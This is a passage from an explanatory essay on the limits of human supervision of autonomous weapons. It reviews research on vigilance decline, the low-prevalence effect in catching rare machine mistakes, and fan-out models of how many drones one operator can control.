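According to Klein and Feltmate, all three explanations were in print by 1963. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion became stricter during a watch while sensitivity stayed the same, although their participants' detections did not fall. Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a clock whose steadily moving hand sometimes paused briefly, and they found that sensitivity did fall. This happened even when participants had to choose between answers, which removes the effect of their caution. Jerison and Pickett emphasised the observer's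 decision whether to look. Someone who is daydreaming reports nothing, so hits and false alarms both stop. In the data, this is hard to tell apart from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

In the 1970s Raja Parasuraman tried to reconcile the results by arguing that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In one of his experiments, people listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, so each sound contained everything they needed to judge it. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder than usual. Sensitivity declined only among those who listened for the louder tone at the faster rate. Hits and false alarms both fell in every group, so the criterion almost certainly became stricter in all of them.

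If Parasuraman was right, the way a supervisor's performance declines depends on how often tracks appear. When few appear, the supervisor mainly becomes more reluctant to report anything. During a raid, tracks come quickly and the supervisor has to compare each one with a memory of how hostile tracks behave, and so may also get worse at telling hostile tracks from others.

In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity had fallen in the vast majority of them, including in slow tasks and tasks that made no demands on memory. For about twenty years, many researchers took the vigilance decrement to be largely a loss of sensitivity.

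### How caution can look like lost sensitivity

Thomson and colleagues then argued that much of this loss might be an artefact of the measurement. Observers in vigilance experiments make very few false alarms, and often none. When people become more cautious, their hits and false alarms should both fall, but a count of zero cannot fall further, so the researcher sees only the drop in hits.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. An observer's true sensitivity stays at 4 throughout the watch, but their criterion rises from 1 to 2. Each half of the watch contains 100 non-signal events.

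| | First half of watch | Second half of watch |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity (d′) | 4 | 4 |
| True criterion (c) | 1 | 2 |
| Hit rate | 84% | 50% |
| False alarms in 100 events | 0 | 0 |
| Measured sensitivity (d′) | 3.6 | 2.6 |

The true false-alarm rate is about 0.1% in the first half and far lower in the second, so in 100 events the observer will probably make no false alarms in either half. A false-alarm rate of zero would make d′ infinite, so researchers have to substitute a small number, such as half a false alarm, or 0.5%, for which z is about −2.6. Because this number is the same in both halves, measured sensitivity falls as z(hit rate) falls from 1 to 0, even though the observer can tell signals from non-signals as well as before.

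To test the idea, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a series of words and respond to any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For another, some named animals without four legs, which are easier to mistake for targets and so produce more false alarms. Sensitivity appeared to fall in both groups when the researchers counted all responses. But when they compared only the four-legged animals with the other animals, the criterion became stricter and sensitivity did not fall.

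Fraulini and colleagues replied that Thomson and colleagues' argument had theoretical and methodological problems. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature, and point out that their challenge was aimed at short "modern" tasks. They accept that too few false alarms, lapses of attention and guessing can each make sensitivity seem to decline when it hasn't, but they think it unwarranted to conclude that the decline is never real. They want researchers to sort tasks by type again, as Parasuraman did, using methods that avoid these false declines.

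A newer method is to vary the strength of the signals and plot how often people detect each strength. Lapses of attention make people miss even the strongest signals some of the time, whereas greater caution makes them miss only the doubtful ones. The first analysis of this kind found all three changes: a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, later studies confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses. The evidence for those two is now fairly good. Sensitivity probably also falls somewhat in fast, difficult tasks, but how much is uncertain.

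Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, propose a better test. Participants watch a stream of images, most of which last 800 milliseconds, and respond when one lasts 1,120 milliseconds. Detection falls within three minutes, so researchers could produce the decline several times in one session. False alarms are rare in this task too, but Skinner and Giesbrecht suggest making them more common by changing the instructions or rewards. They have not yet reported testing this.

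Jerison objected to an earlier version of this idea decades ago. He argued that real watchkeepers make few false alarms, so a task changed to produce more of them might no longer test watchkeeping. This is a fair concern and one reason to want evidence from several kinds of task.

People may become more cautious during a watch because they start out expecting too many signals, an explanation that an analysis of 30 published studies supports. As the watch goes on, they learn how rare signals are and report fewer, until the number of reports roughly matches the number of signals. If this is right, part of the decline in the laboratory comes from newcomers adjusting to the job. An experienced operator who already expects very few machine mistakes might show no such decline, but only because that operator was reluctant to report them from the start.

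### Too much work, too little, or something better to do

Psychologists also disagree about what causes the decline. Overload theories treat watching as hard work that gradually uses up a limited mental capacity. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports evidence that fits this view. People detect fewer signals when the harmless events between them come faster, and they also do worse when events arrive at irregular intervals, which gives them no predictable moments to rest.

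Underload theories hold that watching is so monotonous that arousal falls and attention drifts. The sudden recovery after Mackworth's telephone call fits this explanation better than exhaustion, because a short message could easily have made someone more alert but could hardly have restored an exhausted capacity. A half-hour break does not distinguish between the two explanations, because it would relieve both exhaustion and boredom.

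According to the opportunity-cost account, people direct their attention to whatever seems most worthwhile. After half an hour without an event, thinking about something else may seem more worthwhile than watching a pointer.

In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) looked for signs of all three in two experiments with 123 people. Letters appeared on a screen, and participants pressed a foot pedal for every letter except X. They first did this task alone, then repeated it while using a steering wheel to keep a cursor on a moving target. Each session lasted about 12 minutes, with gaps of one to four seconds between letters.

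In the first experiment, with both tasks running, participants pressed the pedal for about 98% of the letters that called for it. This rate hardly changed, but their responses became steadily slower. They also wrongly pressed the pedal for nearly 30% of the Xs. With gaps of one or four seconds between letters, their ability to hold back improved at first and then got worse, while at two seconds it stayed level. Rann and Almor attribute the later decline to overload at the fast pace and to falling arousal at the slow one. In the slower conditions, steering also got worse towards the end while participants kept up their hit rate on the letters, which suggests they were prioritising the letter task.

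The second experiment removed the two-second gap and gave people more practice at steering. Hits stayed level at the slow pace. At the fast pace they were lower overall and rose before falling.

Rann and Almor conclude that all three accounts are partly right. That is plausible, and Klein and Feltmate also doubt that any single explanation is enough. But Rann and Almor's experiments only weakly support this conclusion, because they did not measure arousal directly and used the pace of the letters to decide which theory a decline supported. The task is also nearly the reverse of watchkeeping, since participants had to respond to 80% of the letters. Skinner and Giesbrecht cite earlier researchers who argued that tasks like this largely test whether people can stop themselves from responding.

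Performance was steadier at the middle pace, so a designer might try to keep a supervisor's workload near that level. That would be difficult in an air defence unit, because the enemy largely decides how quickly tracks appear.

Missy Cummings, whose Tomahawk experiment showed operators approving a computer's wrong recommendations, also studied underload in a setting much closer to weapons supervision. For a 2013 paper on boredom and distraction, she and her colleagues at MIT had people supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. Software handled most of the work, and the operator had to act only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the condition.

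Participants spent almost half of the time distracted. The best performer was attentive for most of the session, but the second-best scored only about 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it. He kept returning to the display often enough to help the software when needed.

This is encouraging for jobs in which a request can wait a few minutes, because an operator who glances at the screen every five minutes can deal with most requests. But that operator would miss most one-minute veto periods unless an alarm sounded, and the software can only sound an alarm for a problem it has detected.

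### Do trained crews do better?

Laboratory volunteers are often students with nothing at stake. Rann and Almor's participants received course credit. One could reasonably expect a trained crew that knows a mistake could kill people to perform better.

The problem appeared in the field before researchers took it into the laboratory. Radar observers over the Bay of Biscay missed submarines, though their flights were long and tiredness probably accounts for some of the misses. The signal detection theorist John Swets reviewed about 30 studies from the 1970s, roughly half of them from industry, such as inspection work. He found that people consistently applied a stricter criterion for reporting a signal as time passed. Sensitivity often did not fall, and when it did, the loss was around 20%.

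Lack of motivation can't be the whole explanation either, since a similar decline appears in animals. Klein and Feltmate describe experiments in which rats and jumping spiders responded less as a session went on, and caffeine reduced the decline. Dolphins, however, kept detecting target sounds for at least 120 hours, probably because they can sleep with half of the brain at a time.

Some of the most realistic laboratory tasks, however, have produced little or no decline in performance. Adams and his associates gave people complex displays with between 6 and 36 sources, any of which could produce a signal at any moment, and performance had barely fallen even after several hours. Yet Jerison had found that when people watched three displays, performance declined from the first signal. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes this conflict as perplexing. Later experiments suggest that adding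 a little mental work keeps performance steady, while adding too much makes it decline again.

Practice may also help. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they could detect a signal almost without effort, and they then performed steadily throughout a watch. Military trainers could do the same for any signal that always looks the same. Machine mistakes vary much more, so a crew might learn to spot one familiar kind of false track automatically but still have to reason through a new one.

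Evidence from accidents is of limited use in judging how long people can keep watching. Hemmerich and colleagues note that inattention causes almost a third of fatal road accidents, which shows that people stop paying attention even when their own lives are at risk, but not that their attention gets worse the longer they drive.

Laboratory results are hard to apply to real watches mainly because real signals are so much rarer. Mackworth's participants had about a dozen signals in half an hour. See writes that sentries commonly stand six-hour watches for weeks without detecting anything significant. If there is only one intruder a year, researchers cannot measure how a sentry's hit rate changes over a watch, and if the sentry misses that intruder, there may be no record of it. The same is true of a supervisor whose weapon makes a serious mistake once in several months.

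Even if performance did not decline over time, that would be only limited reassurance. People who watched Adams's complex displays did nearly as well after several hours as at the start, but they missed signals throughout.

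## Why are rare machine mistakes missed even by alert people?

Even a rested operator in the first minute of a watch can miss a machine's mistake, because mistakes are rare. People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Prevalence is the share of inspected cases that contain what the observer is looking for. For the supervisor of an autonomous weapon, it is the share of attacks in which the machine is wrong, so it falls whenever engineers make the machine more accurate.

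### Missing a target in plain view

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search for targets in cluttered images somewhat like X-rays of luggage. Each image stayed on the screen until the volunteer answered. Volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked people to find a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Participants missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 19% when a tenth did, and 31% when one in fifty did. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the increase, because half of the participants saw the displays with rare tools first and the order made no systematic difference. The researchers had also told everyone when tools would be rare and urged them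 not to answer "absent" automatically.

Another group did the same task but could press a key to reverse their previous answer. They missed only 4%, 10% and 10%. Many people had evidently noticed the tool just as they pressed the wrong key, and Fleck and Mitroff concluded that the effect came largely from answering too fast. If so, a supervisor needs a way to reverse a hasty decision. A Patriot crew can do this by aborting a missile in flight, but only until it hits.

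Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect would explain radiologists' misses, because radiologists typically study an X-ray for 30 to 90 seconds. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, half showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session and missed 12%.

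The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, because researchers cannot raise the cancer rate in a real clinic to 50% without the radiologists noticing. But the radiologists missed more cancers when they believed they were judging real patients, so low motivation is not a good explanation. All six radiologists in the laboratory session found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

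Airport screeners show the effect too. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, describes an experiment in which screeners searched several sets of bags. Banned objects were rare in all but one set. Screeners were better at detecting the objects in that set, and they remained better in the next one, when the objects were rare again.

Detection can fall much further for the very rarest targets. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This matters for weapons because an overall error rate of 1% may include dozens of different mistakes, and a particular one, such as confusing an airliner with a missile, might be far rarer.

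### Why people report less

Rarity could make people less able to detect a signal (lower sensitivity) or less willing to report one (a stricter criterion). Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), in *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, distinguished between these effects. According to Klein and Feltmate, participants saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one disk was slightly larger than the rest. Five groups each watched for 40 minutes, with a larger disk in 2%, 6%, 18%, 24% or 36% of the rows, depending on the group.

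When signals were more common, people detected a larger share of them but also reported more signals that weren't there. Higher sensitivity would have reduced these false alarms, so people must instead have changed their criterion, demanding stronger evidence when signals were rare.

Later research supports this. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that striking results were easier to publish, so the true effect is probably somewhat smaller.

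People also give up searching sooner when targets are rare. Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011), in *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*, had people look for guns and knives in simulated luggage. Participants took an average of 2.7 seconds to decide that a bag was safe when 94% of the bags contained a weapon, but only 1.2 seconds when 6% did. Someone supervising an autonomous weapon who gives up early might not check the flight history of a track that looks hostile.

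These expectations build up slowly. In an earlier experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert gradually raised and lowered how often targets appeared over 1,000 trials. People's error rates lagged behind, as if averaging over about four dozen cases. Ishibashi and colleagues told participants the exact chance of a target before each trial, but this only modestly changed how long they searched. A warning at the start of a shift may therefore do little to offset the experience of fifty correct attacks. If the enemy then starts to deceive the machine and its error rate jumps, the supervisor may need dozens more cases to adjust, and the raid could be over by then.

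Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a newer rival explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They studied 60 people searching for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. As in the experiments on long watches, such lapses can look like a stricter criterion for reporting a target. Lapses probably explain some misses, but not the ones people corrected a moment later, since those people had been looking.

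All of these people were searching for objects, whereas the supervisor of a weapon checks a decision that a machine has already made. Judging whether two photographs show the same person is closer to that job. Papesh and colleagues, whose work Caruso and colleagues summarise, found the low-prevalence effect in this task too, but only when participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) studied airport screeners working with fallible decision aids. Their task is closer still, although airport staff can open a suspicious bag and look inside. The claim that supervisors will miss rare machine mistakes is still largely inferred from related tasks, but the effect appears in so many of them that it would be surprising if supervisors were exempt.

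### A supervisor who makes as few errors as possible

A stricter criterion can be the right response when mistakes are rare. Suppose an operator has a d′ of 2, as in the earlier example, and wants to make as few errors as possible. Letting a mistaken attack proceed and stopping a sound one each count as one error.

This operator should stop an attack only if the machine is more likely to be wrong than right. When sound attacks outnumber mistaken ones by 99 to 1, the evidence has to fit a mistake 99 times better than it fits a sound attack just to make the odds even. For two bell curves of equal width, the ratio of their heights at a distance x from the midpoint is e^(d′x). Setting this equal to the odds gives the best criterion:

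c = ln(sound attacks ÷ mistaken attacks) ÷ d′

The two rates then follow, with Φ converting a position on the standard bell curve into a proportion (the reverse of z):

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

**If half of the attacks are mistakes**, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so c = 0 and the hit rate is Φ(1), or 84%.

If one attack in 100 is a mistake, the ratio of correct attacks to mistaken ones is 99 and its natural logarithm is about 4.6, so c = 2.3. The hit rate is Φ(1 − 2.3) = Φ(−1.3), or about 10%. The false-alarm rate is Φ(−3.3), or about 0.05%.

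In 10,000 attacks with 100 mistakes, the operator in the second case catches about 10 mistakes, misses the other 90 and wrongly stops five sound attacks, making about 95 errors in total. An operator who never intervened would make 100, so a fully alert person with a decent display, following the best possible strategy, reduces errors by only about 5%.

The result depends on treating both kinds of error as equally bad. Suppose instead that letting a mistake through is 99 times as bad as stopping a sound attack. The operator should then divide the ratio of 99 by 99, which gives 1, and c returns to 0. The hit rate is 84% again, but the operator now also stops about 16% of sound attacks. Across the 10,000 attacks, the operator stops 1,571 sound ones to catch 84 mistakes, or about 19 for each mistake.

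Whether it is acceptable to stop one sound attack in six depends on the weapon. If it attacks parked vehicles, stopping a sound attack usually means losing an opportunity that may come again. If it defends a base against missiles, each sound attack the operator stops may let a missile through, and few commanders would accept that rate.

Higher sensitivity also greatly reduces misses. In the luggage experiment by Ishibashi and colleagues, d′ was 3.6. By the formula, an error-minimising observer with that sensitivity would miss 15% of the weapons at 6% prevalence and 4% at 50%. Participants actually missed 15% and 6%. At 1% prevalence, the error-minimising observer would miss 30%, compared with 90% for the operator whose d′ is 2. Giving supervisors a better sensor or display may therefore help more than urging them to try harder.

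People respond to the consequences of a miss, but not enough to stop missing rare targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, although prevalence had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* reports that the problem persists even when the target is dangerous. *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, in Scientific American, attributes this to people having surprisingly little voluntary control over this part of their behaviour. An operator who believes that a wrongful attack would be a catastrophe may still apply a criterion suited to a machine that is nearly always right.

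### When a more accurate machine still does less harm

As the machine improves, its supervisor catches a smaller share of the mistakes that remain. The table shows this for an operator with a d′ of 2 who minimises total errors over 10,000 attacks.

| Machine's error rate | Mistakes | Share caught | Mistakes that go through | Sound attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 46% | 539 | 161 |
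| 1% | 100 | 10% | 90 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.7% | about 10 | fewer than 1 |

As machine mistakes become rarer, the operator becomes almost useless, but fewer mistakes get through as long as the machine's error rate falls by a larger factor than the share of missed mistakes rises. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment without corrections, tools became 25 times rarer and the miss rate roughly tripled, so the share of displays with a missed tool fell from 5% to 0.6%.

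A small improvement in the machine could increase the number of mistakes that go undetected. If its error rate falls from 2% to 1% but the supervisor goes from missing 16% of mistakes to missing 40%, undetected mistakes rise from 3.2 to 4 per 1,000 cases. For a supervisor who starts by missing 16%, cutting the error rate to less than about a sixth of its original level would rule this out, because fewer mistakes would get through even if the supervisor missed all of them.

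That calculation assumes the number of attacks stays the same. In the table, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces the mistakes that go through by a factor of nine. If the armed force then uses the weapon for twenty times as many attacks, more than twice as many mistakes go through as before. The remaining mistakes may also be more serious, or harder to recognise because engineers have already fixed the obvious ones.

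Armed forces can also badly overestimate how many mistakes their supervisors will catch. If trainers test the operator in the example on exercises in which half of the machine's decisions are wrong, the operator will catch 84% of the mistakes. Planners might then expect 16 of every 100 mistakes to get past the operator in service, when about 90 would at a 1% error rate. A more realistic test would take a very long time, because only about one attack in 100 would contain a mistake.

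### Can anything make people catch more?

Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback increased the detection of rare targets, and false alarms increased as well.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered test cases through the work instead. Participants looked for a letter among similar letters, and some trials contained a target planted by the experimenters. Scattering the tests worked about as well as a burst. In the last of the four experiments, participants found 74.4% of the real targets when there were also planted ones, and 68.7% when there were not. False alarms stayed very rare, and eye tracking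 in another experiment suggested that the tests drew people's gaze towards features of the planted targets.

A serious drawback of inserting tests is that they may not help people find targets the tests leave out. When participants looked for both T and O but the tests contained only one of the letters, they became no better at finding the other. A military trainer can insert the mistakes a weapon is known to make, but the crew may become no better at noticing one that nobody foresaw.

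Airports already do something similar with threat image projection, which puts a fictitious weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. But *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, reports that some of the projected threats look artificial. This may undermine the method, because screeners could learn to spot the fakes instead of real threats.

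To raise the apparent error rate from 1% to 10%, an air defence unit would have to add 1,000 fake mistakes to every 10,000 real attacks. If the operator in the example treated the fakes as real, the share of genuine mistakes caught would rise from 10% to 46%, and the number of sound attacks stopped would rise from five to about 178. During a raid, each fake would also take time the operator needs for real tracks. A fake friendly aircraft on a shared display might mislead other units, and someone would have to ensure that no launcher could fire at it. Fakes are much easier to use in exercises and quiet periods. The airport screeners still showed the improvement on the next set of bags, but nobody knows whether it would last through weeks of correct attacks.

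Feedback helps against the decline in vigilance during a watch, but it can make the low-prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in the criterion for reporting a target when people received feedback after every trial. If feedback confirms nearly every answer of "no mistake", people learn how rare mistakes are. Researchers have produced the opposite effect with false feedback, making people less cautious about reporting targets by exaggerating how many they had missed. An armed force that lied to its crews about wrongful attacks would probably lose their trust once they found out. Feedback in combat is also uneven, because a crew that stops a sound attack may see the incoming missile hit within a minute, while news of a wrongful attack comes late, if at all.

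**Second readers** reduced the effect in one study cited by Becker and colleagues but not in another. If two operators with a hit rate of 10% judged each attack independently and either could stop it, they would catch less than a fifth of the mistakes. With a criterion of 0, they would catch 97% of the mistakes but also stop 29% of the sound attacks. Real pairs would catch fewer mistakes because they see the same display and have the same experience of a reliable machine. A second operator also doubles the staff, and waiting for both to answer takes up part of the veto period.

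Changing the question may help a little. When Taylor and colleagues asked people which item in a display most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present, people no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones. The effect returned when other researchers then asked whether the chosen item really was a target. Supervisors could ask which of ten planned attacks looks most like a mistake and examine that one most closely, but they would still have to decide whether to stop it.

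Having the weapon flag its own uncertainty looks more promising in theory. Suppose that a weapon makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 attacks and flags 5% of the attacks as doubtful, including 80 of the mistakes. Mistakes then make up 16% of the 500 flagged attacks. The operator in the example would catch about 45 of those 80 mistakes, more than four times as many as without flags, and would stop only about 14 sound attacks.

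The example assumes that flagged attacks are no harder to judge than others. This is doubtful, because poor sensor data would hinder the operator as well as the machine. The example also leaves 20 mistakes among the 9,500 unflagged attacks, all made with high confidence by the machine, and the operator would catch fewer than one of them. An enemy who learns how the flags work could try to cause more of these mistakes with convincing decoys, or could jam the sensors until the machine flags nearly everything and the flags no longer help the operator find mistakes.

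## How many weapons can one person supervise?

The Pentagon wants one operator to direct a fleet of vehicles, which would be a large change from current practice. US civil rules still allow a person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026). In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said military drones also normally had at least one operator each.

Researchers usually measure the limits of one person's attention by fan-out, the number of vehicles that person can control with acceptable performance. The idea dates from work on ground robots in the early 2000s. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, still presents fan-out as the way to estimate how many drones one person can control.

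### The basic formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe a simple robot that is ordered to drive south-east and then ignored. It makes good progress until it meets a tree, then stops and waits. Neglect time is how long a robot can be left alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long an operator needs to bring it back to an acceptable level.

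Each vehicle therefore goes through a cycle of neglect and interaction, and it takes up this share of the operator's time:

share = interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)

If one vehicle takes up a tenth of the operator's time, the operator can look after ten. Fan-out is therefore 1 divided by the share, which simplifies to:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a patrol drone works alone for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help. Each drone takes up 30 of every 330 seconds of the operator's time, so one person can control 300 ÷ 30 + 1 = 11 drones. At any moment, ten are working alone and the operator is helping the eleventh.

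Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, give two extreme cases. A car has almost no neglect time, so nobody can drive two at once. A factory robot may run for months after a day of setup, so one person can look after a great many. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used the same kind of measurement to work out which combinations of robots one person could manage.

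A higher fan-out is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that engineers can lengthen a robot's neglect time just by slowing it down, because it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but the slower robot also takes longer to reach its target.

### Nobody can be busy all the time

With 11 drones, the operator in the example is busy every second of the shift. Several studies have found that performance gets significantly worse when utilisation, the share of working time an operator spends on tasks, exceeds 70%. Each drone in the example takes about 9% of the operator's time, so utilisation is 64% with seven drones and 73% with eight. This limit alone reduces the maximum from 11 drones to 7.

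Some of the evidence for the 70% limit comes from an experiment on Tomahawk cruise missiles, which operators can redirect in flight. Missy Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel on a simulation in which each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. The missiles flew themselves, while the operator watched them on a map, sent them to new targets when the situation changed, and handled some secondary tasks.

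Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, report that people supervising 16 missiles performed significantly worse than those supervising 8 or 12 and had poorer situation awareness. The results were the same whether new targets appeared every two minutes or every four. They note that air traffic controllers who only give high-level instructions also perform significantly worse with more than about 16 aircraft.

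The limit of 12 missiles is not well established. Only about 14 people supervised each number of missiles, and the experiment did not test any number between 12 and 16. Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, gave 42 students the same three numbers of missiles and failed to confirm the earlier estimates. Students may differ from naval personnel, but a limit that depends on the operator is not much use as a general rule.

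Average utilisation also doesn't show what happens when several vehicles need help at once. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), researchers measured how much human help one robot needed while learning each of four tasks. They calculated that ten such robots would keep one person busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, far below 70%. But they cautioned that these averages put no limit on how many robots might call for help at once or how long a robot might wait.

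### Vehicles that have to wait

Wait time is how long a vehicle that needs attention goes without it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add it to the interaction time in the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits an average of 45 seconds for its 30 seconds of help, fan-out falls from 11 to 300 ÷ 75 + 1 = 5. With five drones, the operator spends only 40% of the time helping them. Someone judging workload by utilisation alone would see no problem and might well add more drones.

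A vehicle may have to wait while the operator is busy with another, and the length of the queue depends on the number of vehicles. The table uses the same invented drones, but their neglect and interaction times now vary randomly, following exponential distributions with means of 300 and 30 seconds. It assumes that the operator notices every problem immediately and handles problems in the order they arise.

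| Drones | Average wait before the operator starts to help | Requests that wait more than 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 seconds | 3% |
| 5 | 14 seconds | 17% |
| 7 | 25 seconds | 29% |
| 11 | 64 seconds | 58% |

Going from 5 drones to 11 roughly doubles the fleet but makes the average wait more than four times as long. This assumes an operator who never misses anything, but a real operator may not realise for some time that a vehicle needs help.

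### Twelve people and four drones

Cummings and Mitchell measured how much each source of delay matters in an experiment with 12 people. Nine were serving officers or in officer training, and nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated military drones. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences.

The drones started with a planned route and a list of targets. The participants watched their progress, changed the plan when something unexpected happened and answered questions from a simulated superior. Everyone did two 30-minute sessions, a quieter one with seven events that required a new plan and a busier one with 13. The simulation ran several times faster than real time.

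Three people worked with each of four levels of computer support:

- **Manual.** A table of text listed targets and times for each drone.
- **Passive.** The computer showed the same information as coloured timelines.
- **Active.** The computer also highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at once, and suggested ways to spread out the work.
- **Superactive.** The computer armed and fired the drones' weapons itself, after giving the operator 30 seconds to veto each action. This was management by exception.

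The researchers used mouse clicks and time stamps to sort the delays by cause. On average, drones spent 35 seconds queueing while the operator helped another drone, 82 seconds waiting while the operator worked on the drone's own problem, and 264 seconds waiting because the operator had not noticed that anything was wrong. For example, a participant might forget to fire and leave a drone circling over its target, or let a drone fly into a danger zone. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

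When Cummings and Mitchell put the delays from the busier session into the formula, predicted fan-out fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the computer support. The smallest drop was in the superactive group, probably in part because its drones fired without waiting for someone to press a button. The predicted number of drones still fell in that group because participants failed to notice other problems.

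The active support backfired. Participants who could see future bottlenecks fixated on easing them and kept asking to reschedule attacks, so they failed to notice drones that needed immediate help. According to the revised formula, they could not effectively control even the four drones they had.

Each group had only three people, so one unusually inattentive participant could have changed its result considerably, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. The 36% and 67% are also changes in a prediction. Everyone supervised exactly four drones, so the experiment did not show at what number people begin to fail. The researchers also classed a problem as unnoticed when they could not detect the operator doing anything else, so they may have counted some silent thinking as inattention.

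The ranking of the delays is more convincing than their exact sizes, because unnoticed problems caused more than seven times as much delay as queues. Faster controls shorten interactions and therefore queues, but they do little to help a drone when its operator doesn't realize it has a problem.

### The operator's guess

Researchers have known since the early experiments that the basic formula tends to overestimate how many vehicles one person can supervise. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress without help. These times were much longer than people left robots alone in practice. When users saw a robot heading for a dead end, they redirected it early. Many also gave the robots short, safe tasks because they did not trust them to handle small difficulties.

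Interaction time also grows with the number of vehicles. Before typing a command, which takes a small part of that time, the operator has to look over all the vehicles, choose one, remember what it was doing and work out a solution. A measurement with one robot leaves out most of the time spent choosing. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme argue in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that average neglect and interaction times are too crude for this reason, and that a good model must also include which vehicle the operator picks and how long the choice takes.

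Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fan-Out Revisited* that the main error lies in neglect time itself, which confuses how long a robot can operate alone with how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that bound as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate. In their experiment, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, and the new model was more accurate.

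An operator who misjudges how long the invented drones can work alone can waste about half of what they could do. Each drone can work alone for 300 seconds. A nervous operator who checks each one after 120 seconds spends 30 of every 150 seconds on it, and so can manage only five. An overconfident operator with 11 drones leaves each one for 600 seconds. Each drone then works for 300 seconds, is in trouble for another 300 and gets 30 seconds of help, so only about five of the 11 are working at any moment.

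Better autonomy helps only if operators update their estimate of neglect time, which is how long they can safely leave a drone unattended. If a software update doubles a drone's neglect time, a crew that remembers the old version may go on checking it as often as before. Overestimating neglect time is more worrying for weapons, because jamming or an unfamiliar target can suddenly shorten it.

*Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports that the new model again outperformed two older ones, this time on a different task. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found the same in three experiments and extended the model to operators who give orders to groups. All this work comes from one research group, so it would be valuable for other researchers to test the model.

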